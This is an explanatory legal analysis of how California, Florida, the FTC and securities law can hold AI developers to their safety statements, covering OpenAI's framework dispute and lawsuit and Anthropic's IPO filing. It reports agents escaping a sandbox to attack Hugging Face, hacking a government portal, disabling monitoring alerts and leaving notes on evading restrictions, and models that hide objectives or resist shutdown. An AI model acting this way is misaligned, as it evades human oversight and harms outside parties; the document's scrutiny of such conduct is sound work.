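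This assumes that the Preparedness Framework was the document that bound OpenAI under SB 53 in February. In the reply Nolan reported, OpenAI disputed what the framework meant but did not dispute that it was binding. If a different document bound OpenAI, the claim that it broke its legal framework would fail, though the company's statements about managing catastrophic risk would still have to be true.

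### What happened after the complaint

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation, and it has announced no case over GPT-5.3-Codex. Its November suit against OpenAI concerned the Hugging Face attack and alleged public nuisance and unfair competition, as CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reported, so no court has ruled on what the disputed row means.

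OpenAI had promised to make its meaning explicit in future versions of the Preparedness Framework. In May it published a different document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, as its framework under SB 53. The new document contains nothing equivalent to the disputed row. It defines dangerous hacking ability in nearly the same way, but omits the safeguards that the Preparedness Framework attached to those definitions.

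| | Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Model can automate attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets | High: requires misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use | Tier 2: no specific safeguard |
| Model can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets | Critical: halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Tier 3: no specific halt |
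| General rule on safeguards | Specific requirements by category and level | "Appropriate" measures that bring risk to "acceptable levels" |

OpenAI had a legitimate reason to write a second document. The Preparedness Framework covers harms that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars, while SB 53 sets far lower thresholds for catastrophic risk. The new framework uses thresholds close to the law's. When OpenAI (2026) published it, the company also said that the older framework remained the foundation of its approach and went beyond legal requirements.

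But the change makes a similar complaint much harder to bring. If OpenAI now skips a safeguard that only the Preparedness Framework requires, it does not automatically violate SB 53. The attorney general would have to show that the company also failed to take "appropriate" measures or made a false statement about what it was doing. The older framework still has some legal force under the false-statement rule, because if OpenAI claimed to have followed it when it had not, that could be a false statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk.

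The argument over wording returned in July, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Nolan's later article, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models...* (2026), reports that several safety experts said the models had reached the Critical level, at which the Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to halt development. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said the models had clearly shown long-range autonomy, since they had reportedly worked on their own for days. But he acknowledged that OpenAI could dispute the Critical rating. One of the two ways to reach it requires a model to find previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the flaws used in the attack qualified.

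In August OpenAI said that a new model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level. It paused one form of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and kept its largest planned run on hold, while some Astra training continued under stricter security. The Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" only until it has "specified" adequate safeguards, and the company could say that it had done so, though a reader might expect a halt to involve more than these measures. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promised to "evolve" the framework but did not mention the row that had caused the dispute in February.

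By November, OpenAI was monitoring every internal deployment in which a model could use tools. It had also begun to require safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026). OpenAI attributed the stronger safeguards to the Hugging Face incident.

### A standard that the company can rewrite

Johnston said the law asks a company to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice", communicate honestly about it and follow it. He meant that OpenAI had failed to meet a very low standard. But because companies choose their own plans, a more careful company may never violate the law. SB 53 lists ten subjects that a framework must address, including capability thresholds, outside assessments and the risks of internal use, but sets no minimum for any of them.

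A developer can also loosen its framework without anyone's approval. It has 30 days after a material change to publish the new version and a justification, but the act does not require the justification to be a good one. A company could weaken a safeguard on March 1, release a model on March 2 and explain the change on March 31. The justification would have to be truthful, because it is a statement about managing catastrophic risk, but the company could simply say that it found the safeguard too expensive, if that was true.

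OpenAI might even have avoided the February dispute by changing the row before the release and giving its reasons. It is unclear whether its note in the system card explained the framework or amended it. Unless autonomy had always been a condition, OpenAI had materially changed the framework and had to publish a revised text, with a justification, within 30 days.

The law also gives companies a reason to promise less. Suppose one developer promises to stop training if a model scores above 50 on a hacking test, while its competitor promises "appropriate measures". Both train a model that scores 60 and continue training. The first has broken the law and the second almost certainly has not, though their models are equally dangerous. OpenAI's new framework resembles the second promise. Anthropic likewise keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy separate from the document it uses to comply with California's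 law.

#### The case for flexible rules

Ziosi and colleagues defend the approach as a response to limited knowledge. Lawmakers who fix detailed rules now may entrench ones that do not work, but waiting may expose the public to serious harm. Companies have much of the expertise, and the evidence they disclose can inform later laws.

OpenAI's changes to its hacking tests support this argument. The company introduced simulated attacks in April 2025, rebuilt another set of challenges in July because some had become trivial, and added harder attack scenarios in August, November and February. If California had written the April tests into law, it would have been enforcing outdated tests within a year.

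That is a good reason to let tests change, but a weaker reason to let the company alone decide how to respond to a bad result. A law could let developers choose their own tests but require them to announce a weaker commitment before they rely on it, and require an outsider to check whether they kept their commitments. Ziosi and colleagues themselves treat government verification as half of the approach, and say that California still needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models. SB 53 requires no audit, and a large developer can comply by truthfully reporting that no outside evaluators took part in its assessments.

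#### What the vetoed bill would have required

California's legislature had passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Developers would still have written their own safety plans, so the bill would not have replaced OpenAI's definitions with the state's. But it would also have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, a legal standard they could not have loosened by editing their plans. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked every year whether each developer had followed the law and its own plan.

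SB 1047's penalties were larger too. For violations that caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety, they could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for later violations. For a model that cost $100 million to train, the maximum would be $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, compared with $1 million under SB 53. OpenAI estimated in August that its expanded monitoring added about 20% to the cost of running the monitored models. A leading laboratory would probably save far more than $1 million by leaving out such a safeguard.

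Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of how people used them, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. He then commissioned the expert report that informed SB 53. Illinois has since passed a law requiring outside audits, as SB 1047 would have done.

### How a false statement would come to light

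The Midas Project based its February complaint on a comparison of two public documents. OpenAI had published both the requirement and, in the system card, an admission that its monitoring fell short, so nobody needed access to its computers. This method works only when a company is candid. If the system card had described the monitoring as "robust", the Midas Project would have had far less evidence.

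The state receives some information that the public does not, including incident reports and summaries of the risks of internal use. But developers also write these, and SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to inspect a laboratory to check them. The attorney general can subpoena documents under general investigative powers, including unredacted versions of the published ones, but still needs a reason to suspect a particular statement. An employee may be the only person who can supply one.

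SB 53 therefore added whistleblower protections to California's Labor Code for employees responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not silence these employees or punish them for reporting a violation of the act to the attorney general, a federal authority, a supervisor, or a colleague with power to investigate. They may also report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe the report, so a covered OpenAI engineer who read the disputed row as the Midas Project did could have reported the company with legal protection without being certain of that reading.

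Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel, update them monthly on any investigation, and brief directors every quarter. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the report contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. From January 2027, the attorney general must publish anonymised information about employees' reports each year.

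SB 53 protects only a small group of whistleblowers. Late amendments narrowed the group, according to Winshell (2025) in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. SB 1047 would have covered contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on catastrophic risk, but SB 53 covers only employees. A contractor hired to attack a developer's safeguards might be the first to learn that a published claim about those safeguards is false, but the act would not protect that contractor. It also would not protect a salesperson who hears a colleague mislead a customer, because the salesperson's job has nothing to do with safety incidents.

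California's general whistleblower law fills part of the gap. It protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to a government agency, so the salesperson could report a false statement that SB 53 forbids. It would not ordinarily protect someone who reported a grave but lawful danger. More dangers may be lawful under a framework that promises only "appropriate" safeguards, and an employee outside the safety team who reported one to the state could risk their job.

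## California's lawsuit against OpenAI over safety promises

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, under laws much older than SB 53. Attorney General Rob Bonta brought one claim under the state's Unfair Competition Law and another for public nuisance, and OpenAI cannot loosen either law by rewriting its safety framework. The claims are still allegations, and OpenAI has so far responded only through its spokesperson.

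### What OpenAI promised and what happened in July

In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026), the state objects to OpenAI's assurances that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in sandboxes strong enough to stop them from escaping and causing damage. It also disputes OpenAI's promise of strict control and constant oversight.

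The main evidence against these statements is the attack on Hugging Face. In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped their test environment, reached the internet and attacked the platform for about two and a half days. About 700 agents took part, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. OpenAI had left out safeguards that it builds into its public models. Omitting them makes sense in a hacking test, because testers learn little about a model's ability if it refuses to hack, but it left only the sandbox and the monitoring to protect everyone else.

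OpenAI's late discovery of the attack may matter more in court than the escape, because even a careful company can have a sandbox fail once. OpenAI's own account is that it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it days later, which is much harder to reconcile with constant oversight. The state also says that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had got out and were misusing other people's resources.

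The state cites other incidents. In June, an OpenAI agent hacked into an Australian government portal for health statistics, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026). Agents also gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off, according to the Associated Press.

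The state's most striking figure is the more than 80 losses of control that OpenAI admitted. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", which could suggest 80 similar attacks. IBTimes UK points out that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The number is also hard to interpret without knowing how many tests OpenAI ran. Eighty failures in 1,000 tests would be 8%, but in a million tests they would be less than 0.01%. The failure rate matters a great deal when judging a claim that monitoring was "robust", but much less for a claim that oversight was constant, since a single long unwatched stretch would contradict it.

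California says OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these losses of control, according to *California kiện OpenAI vì cáo buộc vi phạm an ninh mạng* (2026), a report in the Vietnamese newspaper An ninh Thủ đô. If that is right, the state could also argue that OpenAI misled people by omission, since readers might reasonably assume there were only about 27.

OpenAI's spokesperson denied that the company had stonewalled the state. He told Myrow that OpenAI had briefed Bonta's office several times and had not found another incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack. The company also points to the technical and independent reports it has published since July. None of this shows that its earlier statements were true, and neither does its complaint that every major laboratory has the same problem. That complaint could still help OpenAI argue that its testing was no more reckless than its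 competitors'.

### Three ways to break one law

The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the state needs to prove only one of the three. Bonta had already warned AI companies that legislators wrote the law broadly enough to cover new kinds of deception, as Orrick's *State Attorneys General on Applying Existing State Laws to AI* (2025) explained.

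Under the "unlawful" part of this law, a company that breaks another law in the course of business also breaks this one. The state alleges that OpenAI allowed its agents to access other organisations' systems without authorisation. That could qualify because California makes it a crime to knowingly access a computer without permission. OpenAI would presumably reply that it did not know what its agents were doing. The state could also rely on a violation of SB 53 in this way, without bringing a separate claim under SB 53.

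The test for an "unfair" practice is less settled. In consumer cases, many courts weigh a practice's harm against its usefulness. The nuisance claim involves a similar comparison, since the state argues that the potential harm of unsafe testing outweighs its social value. To decide either point, a judge would have to assess how dangerous OpenAI's testing was, and experts have no agreed way to measure that.

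To prove a "fraudulent" practice, the state has to show only that OpenAI's statements were likely to deceive members of the public. It does not have to prove that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone, that anyone believed the statements or that anyone lost money. California's courts read the law this way because it exists to protect the public, and an honest mistake can mislead a customer as badly as a lie. However, courts consider how a reasonable person would understand the statements, so misleading a few gullible readers is not enough, and puffery remains lawful.

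Suppose a security manager writes that a sandbox is not connected to the internet, unaware that a colleague connected it the day before. The manager has not committed securities fraud, and SB 53 would probably excuse the statement as sincere and reasonable. The Unfair Competition Law has no such exception, although a judge would consider the manager's honesty when setting a penalty. This may be one reason the state alleges that OpenAI acted "knowingly" even though it doesn't have to prove that.

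OpenAI might argue that its posts about research contribute to public debate, which the First Amendment protects more strongly than advertising. Nike made a similar argument in *Kasky v. Nike* (2002) about statements defending working conditions in its suppliers' factories against accusations that it used sweatshops. California's Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that these statements could count as commercial speech, because Nike was making factual claims about its own operations to people who might buy its shoes. Nike later settled, so no court decided whether the statements were false. OpenAI's descriptions of how it tests its models look similar, since they also concern how a company makes its product. A post about whether AI will benefit humanity would be much harder to treat as advertising.

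### Proving a process claim false

Most of the disputed statements are process claims, so the state can try to disprove them without measuring how dangerous a model is. An investigator could test a claim of constant oversight by listing every test run in the relevant months and checking whether each has a monitoring record, whether anyone reviewed the alerts, and how quickly they responded.

In the opening of its complaint, the state uses "strict control" and "constant oversight" as its own descriptions, without quotation marks. At trial, it will need OpenAI's exact words and the dates OpenAI published them. A 2024 statement about the sandboxes OpenAI used that year might have been true regardless of what happened in July 2026.

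The parties could also disagree about what counts as oversight. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that evaluators such as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, have told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models during tests. If OpenAI did this, it could say that software monitored the models continuously. The state could answer that a reasonable reader would expect a person to be ready to intervene. As with GM's "fully driverless", much would depend on how consistently OpenAI had explained the term.

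The claim about sandboxes is closer to a claim about safety. If OpenAI said that models could not escape, one escape proves it wrong. If it said that it had designed the sandboxes to prevent escapes, it could argue that a sound design failed once, much as Cruise could argue that it had designed its cars to meet Level 4. The state would then need evidence about the design, such as an engineer's warning that the sandbox had a flaw.

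#### Getting the records

OpenAI holds nearly all of this evidence. In August, 15 attorneys general told the company to preserve it and warned that courts could penalise it for failing to preserve relevant material. Their letter listed 11 kinds of material, including staff complaints about inadequate safeguards and notes in which an agent reportedly told later agents how to get around OpenAI's restrictions (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). The attorneys general based their account of the incident largely on news stories and public statements, which shows how little an enforcer can learn without the company's files.

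California went further and issued subpoenas, which are legally binding demands for evidence. The state says OpenAI responded with publicly available information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. These messages can show what OpenAI told people, but the state would need internal logs and emails to show that those statements were false.

The lawsuit gives the state stronger tools. In discovery, when each side must hand over relevant evidence, the state can question OpenAI's engineers under oath and ask the judge to penalise the company for withholding documents. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that discovery could produce a fuller account of what happened. A quick settlement could prevent that. The state will need people who can read the logs. Bonta's office said in 2025 that it planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists",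 according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025).

### What counts as one violation

The state is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant. SB 53 allows a penalty of up to $1 million for a single violation. To match that, the state would have to prove 400 violations against one defendant, or 200 if both named defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its operating company, were liable for the same violations.

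How the court counts violations could make that number easy or impossible to reach. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), California accused the company of hiding the risks of its pelvic mesh implants from doctors and patients. The trial judge counted individual communications, including copies of printed material, rather than treating the marketing campaign as one violation or counting each misleading brochure once. He found about 275,000 violations of the Unfair Competition Law and a separate false-advertising law, and set the penalty at $1,250 each, half the maximum, for a total of $344 million.

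The Court of Appeal accepted this general approach but cut the penalty to $302 million, or about 242,000 violations at the same rate. It removed the penalties for sales representatives' conversations with doctors because the state had not proved what the representatives said in them. The same problem would arise if OpenAI's staff had reassured customers by phone, while published statements are easier to prove.

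They are not necessarily easier to count, though. In a case against the online retailer Overstock, which had published misleading price comparisons, the trial judge counted days instead of readers. The Court of Appeal upheld the resulting penalty of $6.8 million in 2017.

The table applies several ways of counting to OpenAI. The quantities are invented, except for the 80 losses of control and the count from the Johnson & Johnson case. The penalties are the maximum for one defendant.

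| What the court counts | Number | Penalty at $2,500 each |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading statements | 10 | $25,000 |
| Losses of control | 80 | $200,000 |
| Days the statements stayed online | 365 | $912,500 |
| Copies or communications, at the Johnson & Johnson count | 242,000 | $605 million |
| Californians who read a statement | 1 million | $2.5 billion |

If a court counted each of the ten statements as one violation of SB 53, the maximum penalty under that law would be $10 million. The maximum is therefore higher under SB 53 if a court counts statements, but higher under the Unfair Competition Law if it counts the members of a large audience. A judge would be unlikely to award the largest sums in the table. The law requires the court to consider how serious, persistent and deliberate the misconduct was, as well as the defendant's wealth, and the US Constitution prohibits excessive fines.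 But the Court of Appeal rejected Johnson & Johnson's argument that its penalty was excessive, partly because the company could afford it.

California could have raised the potential total by adding a claim under the false-advertising law, which has its own $2,500 penalty. It used both laws against Johnson & Johnson and invoked both against the carmakers Hyundai and Kia in the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, Restitution, and Other Equitable Relief*. But under the false-advertising law, the state would have to show that OpenAI knew its statements were misleading or would have known if it had taken reasonable care.

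The state also wants a court order that would make OpenAI install monitoring systems and secure its test environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). The order could matter more than the money. A judge can enforce an order only if it clearly states what the company must do, so "adequate monitoring" would be too vague. The order might specify what share of test runs OpenAI must monitor and how quickly someone must respond to an alert. California could then have measurable requirements for one company without passing a new law, much as NHTSA did when it settled with Cruise. Breaking such an order could cost OpenAI up to $6,000 per violation, and each day of a continuing breach counts as a separate violation.

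### Florida's claims about ChatGPT

Florida had sued OpenAI on June 1, more than five months before California, but mainly over the safety and reliability of ChatGPT. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) objects to advertisements that present the chatbot as dependable help with health care, farming and car repairs without disclosing that it makes mistakes. It also accuses OpenAI of telling parents that ChatGPT was safe for teenagers.

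These claims are harder to test than California's. Florida cites a study in which AI assistants misrepresented the news in about 45% of their answers. The study covered several chatbots, and errors about the news are weak evidence of how often a chatbot misdiagnoses a sick crop. OpenAI did not promise a particular error rate in the advertisements Florida describes, so the state has to show that a reasonable customer would have expected greater accuracy. The company will probably dismiss other phrases as puffery, such as chief executive Sam Altman's description of one model as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". A specific claim about what a parental control does would be much easier to check, because someone could turn the control on and test it.

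Florida is also suing Altman personally, alleging that he directed ChatGPT's safety policies and chose which features to release. California named no executives, although it left room to add up to 100 more defendants. One of Florida's ten counts, reported by PPC Land, is fraudulent misrepresentation, which requires proof that the speaker knew a statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. Florida's claim under its deceptive-practices law does not require this proof, but penalties under that law require at least that OpenAI should have known its conduct was deceptive.

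Florida states that it is making no claim under federal law, probably to keep the case in a state court. But under its deceptive-practices law, judges must give great weight to how the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and federal courts interpret the federal ban on deception.

### What the FTC could add

That ban is in section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act. The FTC treats a statement or omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material to their decisions. Like California, the commission does not have to prove intent. It also expects a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it.

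The FTC's main advantage is that it can investigate the whole AI industry. Myrow reported that it opened such an investigation after the Hugging Face attack, though these investigations can take years. The FTC can order companies to answer written questions under oath even if it does not suspect them of breaking the law. It could ask OpenAI, Anthropic and Google what share of their test runs they monitor and compare the answers with their public statements. The answers would also test OpenAI's argument that every major laboratory has the same problem.

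Outsiders can ask the FTC to act, as the privacy group EPIC (2024) did with a complaint about OpenAI, but they cannot sue under the FTC Act. The FTC's penalties for a first offence are weak. It usually cannot fine a company for an initial deception under section 5, and in 2021 the Supreme Court took away its easiest way of making companies repay customers. A first case therefore often ends with an order that lasts 20 years. Breaking the order can cost more than $50,000 per violation, and each day of a continuing breach may count separately, so a year of unmonitored testing could cost more than $18 million. In data-security cases, the FTC has also required companies to hire outside assessors every two years. A similar order against an AI developer could require an outside check of its monitoring, which SB 53 does not require.

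## Anthropic's stock market listing and its safety statements

California and the FTC can act against a false safety claim without showing that anyone lost money. Investors must have lost money to recover damages, but when a company first sells shares to the public, securities law holds it to a stricter standard than SB 53 does. The company must compensate buyers for a material false statement in its registration statement even if the mistake was honest and reasonable. Anthropic took on this liability in November 2026.

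### What Anthropic told investors

Before a company sells shares to the public, it files a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Anthropic publicly filed its statement on October 26. The SEC declared it effective on November 18, and the shares began trading the next day. Anthropic sold about 956 million shares and existing shareholders sold another 24 million, all at $83 each, for a total of $81.3 billion (Anthropic, 2026).

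The SEC reviews these documents but does not vouch for them. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that the SEC has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus". New shareholders who feel misled can sell or sue, but they have little chance of voting anyone out, because an independent trust elects most of the board and the seven founders control 50.1% of the votes on most other matters.

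Anthropic's warnings about its technology are unusually stark. The company wrote that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people inside Anthropic share the concern (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). It also told investors that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, for example by concealing their objectives. NDTV's *Anthropic Unveils Blockbuster IPO Plan As First-Half Losses Hit $80 Billion* (2026) reports that the models might try to resist shutdown, hide information or behave in ways "resembling blackmail" to stay in operation.

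Anthropic described strict guardrails and programmes that limit some uses to trusted customers (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026)), but it did not promise that they work. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that the company warned that people may circumvent its classifiers and monitoring, and that it may accidentally disable them itself. As an example of misuse, Anthropic cited a Chinese state-sponsored group that manipulated its coding tool in September 2025 to attack roughly 30 targets, succeeding against a few.

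Anthropic called its release decisions judgement calls and said it might fail to identify a capability it should restrict. It may discover some capabilities only after release and then have to withdraw or retrain the model, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026). *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but will not slow its development unless the rest of the industry does too. In a September draft, Anthropic told investors that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models was inherent to staying at the frontier, according to *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026).

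Anthropic used about 80 of the 261 pages in the main part of its draft prospectus to describe risks of all kinds, compared with about 38 of 277 for SpaceX, which owns xAI and listed in June. The page counts do not show which company was more candid, because a long list of things that "could" happen may contain less information than one failure rate.

Most companies write much less about AI. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), a study of more than 30,000 annual reports by researchers at Maastricht University, found that the share mentioning AI risks rose from 4% in 2020 to 43% in 2024, but that many of the disclosures were generic. The Conference Board, a business research group, found that 72% of the companies in the S&P 500 index disclosed a material AI risk in 2025, most often a risk to their reputations.

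### A fact, a forecast and a piece of puffery

Anthropic told investors that "our models write a large and growing share of our code". This is a statement of fact. "Large" is vague, but anyone with access to the company's code records could check whether the share was growing. If the share had fallen for six months before November 18, the statement would have been false.

Anthropic's models are learning to hide their behaviour, and the company also warned that its ability to measure how well their aims match its own "may decline as a result". The word "may" makes this forecast almost impossible to prove wrong, so an investor would do better to argue that the decline had already happened. In the September draft, Anthropic told investors that its models' awareness of tests was already a "significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". If it kept that sentence in the final version,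 an investor would struggle to argue that it had presented the problem as purely hypothetical.

The founders wrote in their letter to shareholders that "Anthropic is a deeply values-driven organization", as Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reported. This is puffery, because nearly every company claims to have values and no test could show how deeply they drive it. In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), a federal appeals court similarly dismissed a suit over a health insurer's statements about integrity and compliance because it thought them too generic for a reasonable investor to rely on, although regulators had found serious compliance failures.

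The line between puffery and fact depends partly on what outsiders can measure. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that the company claimed to have the "strongest safeguards" after a researcher resigned and accused it of gambling with people's lives. A court would probably treat that claim as puffery today. But if an independent laboratory ran the same 2,000 attacks against every leading model and published the success rates, the claim could be proved false. An agreed metric would therefore expose companies to liability for boasts they can now make freely.

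The SEC already pushes companies towards that kind of precision when they describe their finances. Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), a column by a deal lawyer, compares Anthropic's seven drafts. According to the column, the first draft included the phrase "the fastest enterprise adoption of any technology in history" and the public version did not, although International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* attributes the phrase to the public filing. Anthropic also added caveats to its run-rate revenue, for example that the figure includes money from customers it later cuts off for breaking its usage policy.

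The columnist infers that SEC staff asked for these edits. The staff's letters could confirm this, but the SEC normally publishes them no sooner than 20 business days after a registration statement takes effect, or about December 17. Under 2020 SEC guidance, companies should define any performance measure they use and explain how they calculate it. That guidance would have applied if Anthropic had given investors a failure rate for its safeguards, but no SEC rule requires the company to give one.

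### How Section 11 works

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 covers the registration statement as it stood when it became effective, so for Anthropic the relevant date is November 18. A buyer can sue if the registration statement contained an untrue statement of a material fact, or if it left out a material fact that the rules required or that was needed to keep its other statements from being misleading. System cards and interviews fall outside Section 11 unless the company makes them part of the registration statement.

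The issuing company has almost no defence once a buyer proves a material misstatement. The buyer need not show that the company acted intentionally or recklessly. For roughly the first year, the buyer also need not show reliance on the misstatement, so even an investor who never read the document can sue. Congress chose this rule because the company controls the information and receives the proceeds. The company can escape liability by proving that the buyer knew the truth, and it can reduce the damages by proving that something else caused the losses.

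Directors, the executives who signed the document and the underwriters are also liable under Section 11. Underwriters are the banks that buy the shares from the company and sell them to investors. Anthropic had 22 underwriters, led by Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley. An accountant or other expert is liable for the parts they agreed to certify.

Every defendant except the company can use the due-diligence defence. They must prove that they made a reasonable investigation, believed the statement and had reasonable grounds to believe it. The standard is lower for a passage certified by an expert other than the defendant. A bank can rely on an auditor for the audited accounts, unless it sees warning signs. No comparable profession certifies claims about AI safety, so the bank would normally have to investigate those itself, perhaps by reading incident logs and interviewing the people who ran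 the tests.

This reverses the incentive that the Cruise ruling created. Mary Barra escaped the fraud claim because the investors could not show that she had seen the relevant data. Under Section 11, a director who never looked at the data would struggle to prove that they had investigated reasonably. Courts also consider a director's particular duties. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) lists the Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan and the former White House official Chris Liddell as the members of the safety and risk committee of Anthropic's board. A judge would probably expect them to have asked more about safety than the other outside directors did.

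Under Section 11, investors must sue within a year of when they discovered the misstatement or should have discovered it, and no later than three years after the offering. If a safety claim were found to be false in 2030, it would be too late to sue under that section. No court has ruled on any statement in Anthropic's filing, and no investor appears to have sued over the filing.

#### What the damages could be

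An investor's damages are the price they paid for the shares, up to the offering price, minus the shares' value on the day the lawsuit was filed. Courts usually take that value to be the market price. If the investor sold the shares before the lawsuit, the sale price is subtracted instead.

Suppose someone discovers a false safety statement, Anthropic's shares fall, and investors sue on a day when the price is $60. The most that different buyers could recover is:

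| Buyer | Maximum per share |
|---|---|
| Paid $83 and still holds | $23 |
| Paid $83 and sold at $70 before the suit | $13 |
| Paid $110 on the market and still holds | $23, because the law ignores anything paid above $83 |
| Paid $65 on the market and still holds | $5 |
| Paid $83 and sold at $95 | Nothing |

If all 980 million shares qualified for the full $23, the total would be about $22.5 billion, or about 17% of the $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments that Anthropic disclosed in the filing. The underwriters also had an option to buy another 147 million shares. If they bought all of them, the maximum would rise to $25.9 billion.

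Anthropic could then try to show that other events caused part of the fall. If it proved that $15 of the $23 came from a general collapse in AI shares, damages on the original 980 million shares would drop to $8 each, or $7.8 billion in total. Anthropic must separate the causes itself, which can be difficult when a safety scandal also frightens customers, regulators and investors in other AI companies.

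#### Which shares count

Section 11 protects only people who can trace their shares to the misleading registration statement. The Supreme Court confirmed this in *Slack v. Pirani* (2023). The messaging company Slack had listed 118 million registered and 165 million unregistered shares at the same time, and an investor who bought on the market could not show which kind he had.

Tracing shares to the offering is easy for anyone who bought directly from Anthropic's underwriters. After most listings it is also fairly easy for later buyers, because insiders usually agree not to sell for 180 days, and during that time every share on the market comes from the offering. But Anthropic allowed some directors, officers and employees to sell some of their shares from the first day of trading, according to Legal 500. If those shares came from outside the registration statement, they mixed with the registered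 ones almost immediately. Brokers pool shares without tracking individual ones, so someone who bought on November 23 might be unable to prove where a share came from.

Showing that shares very probably came from the offering may not be enough to trace them to it. In *Krim v. pcOrder* (2005), a federal appeals court rejected a claim by an investor who had bought when more than 99% of the shares on the market came from the offering. The $22.5 billion maximum therefore assumes that investors could trace far more shares than they probably could, especially a year or two after the listing.

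Arbitration could limit investors further by sending each of them to a private hearing instead of letting them sue together. The SEC used to block this by refusing to speed up offerings by companies that required arbitration, but it dropped that policy in September 2025 (Mondaq, *IPO Claims Moving From Courtroom To Conference Room?*). Detailed accounts of Anthropic's governance mention no arbitration clause, and Delaware, where the company is incorporated, probably would not allow one in its charter. Under a 2025 amendment to section 115 of Delaware's corporation law, a company that restricts where shareholders may bring such claims must leave at least one Delaware court open to them. The law firm Simpson Thacher (2025) cited that amendment when it warned companies to check state law before relying on the SEC's new policy.

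### Opinions, silence and warnings

Investors would find Anthropic's release decisions hard to challenge, because they are opinions. The leading case on opinions in a registration statement is *Omnicare* (2015). Omnicare, a pharmacy company, had written that it believed its contracts were legal, and the federal government later accused it of taking kickbacks. The Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong.

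The Court left investors three ways to challenge an opinion. Suppose Anthropic had written, "We believe, based on outside testing, that our safeguards are adequate." Investors could sue if Anthropic had privately thought the safeguards inadequate, or if no outsider had tested them, making part of the sentence false. They could also sue if most outside testers had called the safeguards inadequate, because knowing this would have changed how a reasonable investor saw the opinion.

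A company does not have to disclose every disagreement. The Court gave the example of a junior lawyer who doubts that a practice is legal when six senior colleagues have approved it. Evan Hubinger holds a senior position, leading alignment science at Anthropic, and has put the risk that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. The State of AI argued before the public filing that his statement could contradict the company's disclosures if Anthropic understated the danger. That argument now looks unlikely to help investors, because Hubinger was speaking about future superintelligence and said that the risk from current models was low, and Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could threaten humanity.

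Whether investors can sue over a company's silence depends on which law they use. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), investors sued an infrastructure company for not telling them that a coming limit on sulphur in ships' fuel would hurt its storage business. The Supreme Court unanimously ruled that investors cannot sue under Rule 10b-5 over a pure omission, even if SEC rules required the disclosure. They must identify a statement that the omission made misleading. The Court contrasted this with Section 11, which expressly covers the omission of facts that a company was required to state.

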